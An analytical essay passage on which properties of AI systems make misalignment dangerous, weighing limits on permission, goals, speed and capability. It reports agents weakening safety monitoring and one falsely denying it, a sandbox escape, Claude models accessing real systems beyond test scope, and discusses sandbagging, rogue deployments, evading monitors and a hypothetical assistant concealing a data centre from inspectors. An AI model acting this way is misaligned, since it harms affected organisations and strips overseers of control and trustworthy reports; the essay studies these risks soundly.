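An earlier attempt had much less guidance. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but raised a known lower bound in a closely related question about the zeta function's zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic describes this as an unintended by-product of the request. Claude volunteered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

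Human steering may have made the difference between August and November, but by November OpenAI had also published the argument that Alpöge recognised, and the model may have improved. The August attempt is better evidence of initiative. Claude couldn't reach its goal, but it produced a worthwhile related result and proposed the next steps, including a human check of its own work.

The clearest contrast with the Riemann proof is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any method for solving 3-SAT needs, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, a computer must choose true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that a Claude model had found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input.

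Human steering was therefore important in one famous result and absent from the central step of another. Unsupervised work was easy to accept on both problems because people could state exactly what counted as success and a wrong answer did no damage. A model that can find an algorithm alone under these conditions may still need a person to tell it which of two safety proposals is worth a year's work.

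### A canary or another Deep Blue

Yudkowsky saw the Riemann proof as a warning. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", because people had named it in advance for decades. After earlier results, one could still suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but might soon reach it through the same process.

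Williams recalls a dramatic early warning from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computers to work on it. Nothing like this happened in 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because Claude had no way to do it, and a system will take over resources for a problem only if it both can and needs to.

Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that the kind of intelligence that solves the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI could then settle the hardest mathematical questions but struggle to plan a wedding.

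Marcus gives reasons to expect this. Alpöge and Claude's proof relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds or thousands of people had written for Lean. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus also compares the proof with the 1997 chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little else. His point about checking is good, but the comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude had also translated half a million lines of Bun's code in the same year as the proof.

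Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Marcus and Williams think the success may be confined to subjects with clear tests. Both views predict rapid progress in mathematics and programming, and slower progress where nobody can score the answer, but they differ on how much work can be clearly tested. Yudkowsky counts making better AI as testable work, and Williams thinks the proof resembles that work enough for faster progress to be possible. If they are right, a system that can't do tasks without clear tests, such as planning a wedding, could still help build one that can.

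The result also came much sooner than almost anyone expected. A week earlier, Metaculus forecasters had put it around 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. The surprise is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of what AI can't do, but it is weak evidence about agency, because a narrow system could have surprised people just as much.

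### Why the 2026 results are a poor test

The predictions from before 2026 can be set beside what happened.

| Prediction | What 2026 shows |
|---|---|
| Ngo: AI will be far ahead of people at science before it is good at seeking power | Partly right for mathematics, but general models also became very good at hacking and persuasion |
| Yudkowsky: skill at theorems could spread to dangerous skills relatively slowly if the system is shallow and narrow | Untested, because Claude is neither narrow nor limited to mathematics |
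| Barnett and Gillen: AI that can do hard tasks will plan towards outcomes | Fits, although a person chose the direction of the Riemann proof |
| Gwern: tools will give way to agents | Fits well, since the leading companies sell general agents |

Ngo's prediction has the most mixed record. The models that do extraordinary mathematics still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, which looks like a comparative advantage in abstract work. But in the same year, AI also showed skills much closer to power-seeking than mathematics is. OpenAI's models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, and AI persuaded people better than professional canvassers did.

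This doesn't confirm the red-car argument. Yudkowsky claims that training for one hard skill brings others with it, whether or not anyone wants them. But developers trained these models on a large part of human writing, then trained them further as agents that use computers and finish long tasks. If a company teaches a system to drive both red and blue cars, its skill with blue cars doesn't show that training on red cars alone would have been enough.

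Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks Ngo and Yudkowsky are equally likely to be right. If Yudkowsky is right, the chance of seeing general models that excel at both mathematics and independent work is perhaps 95%. If Ngo is right, it is still about 90%, because companies train for both. Seeing such models should therefore raise confidence in Yudkowsky's view only from 50% to 51% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51).

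A better test would train an AI without agent tasks, on short scientific projects that include choosing experiments, and never reward it for work that lasts longer than a day. Researchers could then measure whether it could plan for months in subjects it had never practised. This would be more informative than testing a system that knew only formal proofs, which Yudkowsky has already conceded might stay harmless. Suppose the chance of finding this long-range planning ability is 60% if Yudkowsky is right and 10% if Ngo is. Finding it would raise confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 86%, and not finding it would lower that confidence to 31%.

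Narrow systems already give Ngo's view some support. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, without planning anything, and RFdiffusion designs new proteins without being able to run a laboratory. But neither does open-ended science, and the disputed cases are those where an AI has to decide what to investigate next. A company that built an AI scientist without agent training would give up a product that customers want, so researchers who want a less agentic AI for its own sake may have to test whether one can work.

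## Which property makes a misaligned system dangerous

A company that builds a less agentic AI scientist gives up customers, which is worthwhile only if agency is what makes a misaligned system dangerous. Some researchers attribute the danger to the permissions people give a system, and others to its competence or a combination of properties. They disagree partly because a disaster has several preconditions and each researcher focuses on a different one.

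### Four steps to a disaster

A misaligned system causes a disaster only if it acquires a harmful aim (A), has an opening to act on that aim (O), would succeed if nobody interfered (S), and nobody stops it in time (N). The probability of a disaster is then

P(A) × P(O | A) × P(S | A, O) × P(N | A, O, S)

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The aim needn't be hostile. An agent that will do anything to finish its assigned task has a harmful aim in this sense.

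The treaty inspectors' assistant could go through all four steps with hardly any autonomy or speed. Suppose its training left it with the aim of protecting one company's AI project. It gets an opportunity when the inspectors ask it for a list of suspicious sites. It succeeds if it can make leaving out a hidden data centre look like an ordinary judgement. Nobody stops it unless a tip or a random visit leads the inspectors to the site before the training run there ends.

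METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) divides the evidence similarly, into motive, means and opportunity. Its "opportunity" includes both having an opening and getting past the safeguards. This section separates the two because permissions mainly determine what openings a system has, while speed mainly determines whether anyone can react.

The table gives rough judgements of how much each property raises the probability of each step. It lists a system's ability to work alone separately from its permission to do so.

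| Property | Harmful aim | Opening | Ability to succeed | Not stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Unclear | Strong: people use the system for more jobs | Strong: large-scale harm takes several skills | Medium: the system may know how monitoring works |
| Ability to work alone | Possibly strong: training on long tasks rewards reaching outcomes | Weak | Strong: harm may require a long plan | Medium: the system can recover from setbacks |
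| Permission to work alone | None directly | Strong | Weak | Strong: people check less often |
| Speed | None directly | Medium: more copies have more openings | Medium | Strong: people have less time to react |
| Competence | Unclear | Medium: people trust a good system with more | Strong | Strong: the system can hide its actions better |

The column on aims is the least certain. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests.

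### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers below are made up and only show how the steps combine.

| Limit on the system | Harmful aim | Opening | Able to succeed | Not stopped | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Fewer kinds of skill | 10% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 0.6% |
| A person approves each consequential step | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 0.4% |
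| Fewer and slower copies | 10% | 70% | 40% | 20% | 0.56% |
| Lower competence | 10% | 80% | 10% | 30% | 0.24% |

The ranking in the last column follows from the chosen numbers, so it doesn't show which limit is best. But halving any factor halves the risk, whichever step it belongs to. The most useful limit is therefore the one that reduces a factor by the largest proportion relative to its drawbacks, and the best choice can change as systems improve.

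Limiting one property can also weaken others. Suppose developers never train a system to plan over long periods, and this also leaves it with weaker aims and less competence. If a person still approves each step, the factors might be 5%, 20%, 20% and 40%, which multiply to a risk of 0.08% instead of 0.4%. But if the red-car argument is correct and skill at hard science brings long-range planning with it, developers could get this extra safety only by giving up much of the science.

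A side effect of limiting capability can also cancel the benefit. Suppose a limit lowers the chance of success from 50% to 30%, but developers compensate for the limit with training that doubles the chance of a harmful aim. The risk then rises from 2% to 2.4% (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5).

### The case for limiting permission

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the more control users hand to an AI agent, the more risk people face. They rank systems by how much of a program the AI model controls.

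| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which the model writes and runs |

The paper draws on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and earlier research to compare each kind of risk across levels of autonomy. Inaccuracy exists at every level, but autonomy makes it worse. A person can ignore a wrong answer from a simple processor, but a multi-step agent may take ten more steps based on its own error. Hijacking, in which an outsider gives an agent instructions to leak private data, does more damage if the agent can act on them without human approval.

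Limiting permission has a large practical advantage because it works without any knowledge of the system's aims, which operators can't check. An approval rule protects against honest mistakes, hijacked agents and misaligned ones, and operators can check whether it is in force.

The paper's review identifies what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level. The levels also describe how a program works without accounting for what depends on it. Claude's translation of Bun belongs at the top of the table because Claude wrote and ran code, but the old version remained available if the new one failed. An assistant near the bottom of the table could do far more harm by leaving one data centre off a list. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer semi-autonomous systems,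 and think the risks of those systems also depend on the tasks' complexity and how people are involved.

### Removing goals instead of permissions

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025 to deal with the first step. It would explain observations and estimate how likely claims are to be true, without having goals for what happens in the world. One part would develop theories about the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities.

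Designing an AI without goals goes further than taking away an agent's permission to act, which leaves an oracle that might still have goals and choose its answers to promote them. If the Scientist AI has no goals, the first factor is close to zero and the other three hardly matter, even for a very capable system. Giving it a goal would take new training or extra software, whereas an operator can restore a permission in a minute.

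However, the extra software may be simple. A program could query the Scientist AI for the action most likely to make the program's owner rich, carry out that action, and repeat. The program and the Scientist AI would then form an agent, and Gwern's argument about incentives suggests that somebody would build it. Bengio's proposal could help restrain such agents, because another copy of the Scientist AI could estimate the chance that a planned action causes harm and block the action if that chance is too high. It is also uncertain whether training an AI to excel at science can avoid giving it goals.

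### Why permission may not matter much

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith's account of which systems could be dangerous concentrates on those with three properties, none of which concerns what a system is permitted to do. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best people at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as hacking or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents accurately enough what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve.

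Leaving out permission makes sense for a system that can acquire it. If the system can persuade an administrator to give it a password, its listed permissions are a poor guide to what it can do. Generality isn't a separate condition either. A system that excels at hacking and persuasion might meet the first condition without being able to cook or drive, so limiting the number of its skills helps only if it removes the ones that let the system gain power.

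These three properties aren't enough for a disaster. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that also have misaligned aims leading them to seek power. An approval rule could still prevent a disaster if it gives the system fewer chances to act before people discover those aims. The rule is most valuable while the system can't get around it.

Yudkowsky's objection applies even if the system never breaks a rule. In his example, a superintelligence designs DNA sequences, and a person retypes them into an email that the system isn't permitted to send itself. The request for a design gives the system an opportunity to cause harm. Some opportunity remains as long as people use a system's answers, and it is larger when nobody can understand the answer than when the answer is an invoice total.

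The objection is weaker when people can test an answer before using it. It is therefore a reason to judge permissions by how well people can check a system's outputs, but it doesn't make permissions useless.

### Where three properties meet

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when its autonomy, generality and intelligence are all high. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least problematic. Examples are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and AlphaGo, which is highly capable at one narrow task (intelligence). He considers systems with two of the properties more useful but riskier, and he opposes building systems with all three.

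If a takeover needs all three, removing any one of them should make a system much less able to carry one out. Society could still keep most of the benefits of AI, because powerful oracles and superhuman specialists would remain legal. Aguirre compares an uncontrolled system to a pet tiger and a tool to a chainsaw, which can also injure people but is dangerous because of how they use it.

Developers could also combine tools into a system that is both general and highly capable. Aguirre accepts this as long as people can monitor and understand how the components work together. That condition is important to the proposal because Zheng and colleagues found that components with modest autonomy can form a more autonomous system, which an inspector would miss by testing only the components.

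Aguirre therefore wants guarantees for whatever autonomy remains. A guarantee would state the probability of a failure and the reason for believing it, as safety cases do in other industries. Some guarantees could be mathematical proofs, for example that people can always shut a program down. Developers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and 2026's progress in computer-checked proofs makes proofs about larger programs more plausible. But even if an off switch is proven to work, people may not notice in time that they should use it.

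Aguirre's essay calls tools "probably manageable", provided they stay about as powerful as the best systems at the time of writing, but it lists personalised persuasion and manipulation as a significant threat from permitted tools. Aguirre thus agrees with Yudkowsky that a system can do harm through its outputs, but expects institutions to cope with the milder harms.

### Speed that defeats correction

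Speed has the weakest connection to aims and the strongest connection to the last step. People can correct almost any mistake if it unfolds slowly and leaves time to reverse it. Suppose people take R hours on average to notice and stop a harmful plan, with response times that follow an exponential distribution. A plan that takes H hours then finishes before they respond with probability

P(N) = e^(−H/R)

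| Time the plan takes | Chance it finishes first if people take 24 hours on average |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1.6% |
| 10 hours | 66% |
| 1 hour | 96% |

Making the system ten times as fast raises the danger about fortyfold at first, but the next tenfold increase raises it by less than 50%, because people are already too slow to respond. If people respond ten times as fast, the effect is the same as slowing the plan down tenfold. A limit on speed is therefore most useful when the plan takes about as long as people take to respond.

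Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that examines a model's actions afterwards from measures that block actions before they take effect. Only blocking helps against irreversible harm that a system can do in an hour.

Some dangerous plans don't require speed. The *Risk Report* also covers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model quietly does less than its best across a lot of safety research. This could go on for a year without any dramatic action to detect. A speed limit wouldn't prevent it, or help the inspectors whose assistant left out a data centre.

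### Openings that nobody meant to give

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved. It then described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it.

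Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and left it connected. A model could have done this without a harmful aim if it believed the instructions and treated the real computers as part of the exercise. The disaster formula leaves out such accidents, although limits on permission and speed reduce them too.

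Claude Mythos 5's actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute are harder to explain as a mistake about the connection, because the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%.

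The rate in ordinary use must be far lower. After the first discoveries, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as serious as the four. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, tasks and definitions of an incident differ. But they fit the idea that opportunity matters a great deal, since the institute had given Mythos 5 a hacking task, switched off its safeguards against misuse and connected it to the internet.

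These incidents support Mitchell and colleagues in one respect, since agents with less freedom to act would have done less damage. They also support Carlsmith, because written permissions didn't reliably restrain the agents. A capable system can exploit a vague instruction or a gap in a sandbox. How well permissions limit a system therefore depends partly on its competence, and a barrier that holds a weak model may fail with a stronger one under the same rules.

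People were also slow to discover some of the cases. One of Anthropic's four cases happened in January 2026. A search in July missed it, and the company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. If a system had a more harmful aim, seven months would be a very long time to leave it uncorrected.

### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Without such capabilities, if a misaligned model repeatedly tried to cause harm, people would probably notice in time to fix the problem.

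A simple model shows when this works. Let each attempt succeed with probability s, and let people catch it and fix the problem with probability c. Otherwise the system tries again. The chance that it succeeds before people catch it is

s / (s + c)

If s is 1% and c is 9%, the system succeeds first 10% of the time. If its competence raises s to 10%, the chance of succeeding first rises to 53%. If its competence instead helps it hide, so that c falls to 1% while s stays at 1%, the chance rises to 50%. A patient system would do better than the formula suggests, because it could wait for an unusually good opening instead of making many poor attempts.

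METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

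METR's judgement implies that the third factor was small, while the others may not have been. Suppose the factors were 20%, 80%, 1% and 50%, which gives a risk of 0.08%. If new models raised the third factor to 50% while the aims, permissions and monitoring stayed the same, the risk would be 4%, which is 50 times as high.

METR's earlier pilot assessment provides similar evidence. In February and March 2026, METR examined internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

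Another METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low in AI research as well. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The protection that limited capability had provided was temporary.

### What a limit on prediction would cap

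If competence is about to change, limiting it is a natural response. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

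OpenAI's reason applies even to perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A perfectly obedient system might still make decisions that nobody understands well enough to correct. Bengio's approach wouldn't remove that danger, because people could also come to depend on a goalless system's answers without understanding them well enough to correct mistakes.

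OpenAI suggests *perplexity* as a shared measure. Let pᵢ be the probability that a model gave to the piece of text that really came next at position i, over N positions. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the *loss*, which developers measure after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

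OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure and others a week earlier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but pointed out that the measure misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code.

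Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o gets 127 on a combined capability score and o1 gets 142.5, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 is more capable.

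Developers could also make the loss look worse without making the model much weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones.

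Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 relays evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. The earlier illustration, in which limiting capability raised the risk from 2% to 2.4%, describes this situation. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a limit on pretraining could plausibly make dangerous capability less likely and misalignment more likely.

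Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project still favour the proposal. They expect a limit to slow progress even though existing pretrained models might already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, creating an "overhang" that could make progress very fast once somebody broke or lifted the limit. They would add limits on research into better pretraining methods. They think a flawed standard with an independent referee is better than none, because companies could improve it later.

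OpenAI hasn't settled the most important details. According to Constantin, its post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Other things to limit

Kaplan would also track how capable models are once training is finished, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures fit the four steps better than loss does. A model's capability affects whether it can succeed, its ability to evade monitoring affects whether people stop it, and faster research leaves people less time to correct mistakes. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Neither Kaplan nor Lorica suggests a direct measure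 of a system's aims, which is understandable if no reliable one exists.

Amodei's plan would slow AI progress without limiting how capable models eventually become. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If each generation would otherwise take 60 days and the wait delayed all work on the next one, a generation would take 74 days and progress would be about 19% slower. If self-improvement shortened a generation to two days, the same wait would make progress 88% slower. The wait would therefore slow progress most when people most needed extra time.

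| Limit | What it caps | Step it mainly affects | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval, as Mitchell and colleagues favour | Permission | Opening; being stopped | Mislead the approver or bypass the rule |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Goals | Harmful aim | Add a goal with outside software |
| Aguirre's closed Gate | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Ability to succeed | Combine permitted systems |
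| OpenAI's perplexity limit | Skill at predicting text | Ability to succeed | Use more reinforcement learning or distort the score |
| Limits based on Kaplan's wider measures | Finished capability, evasion of monitoring and AI's contribution to research | Ability to succeed; being stopped | Perform worse on purpose in tests |
| Amodei's 14-day wait | How quickly models improve their successors | Being stopped | Let a rival go ahead without waiting |

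How much a limit reduces a system's usefulness depends on the job. A system that advises a minister would be almost as useful if it needed approval before acting, but a limit on prediction could make its advice worse. Waiting for approval would do more harm to a system that defends a company against cyberattacks. A limit on prediction might weaken that defense only a little, but only if the attackers' models are under the same limit.
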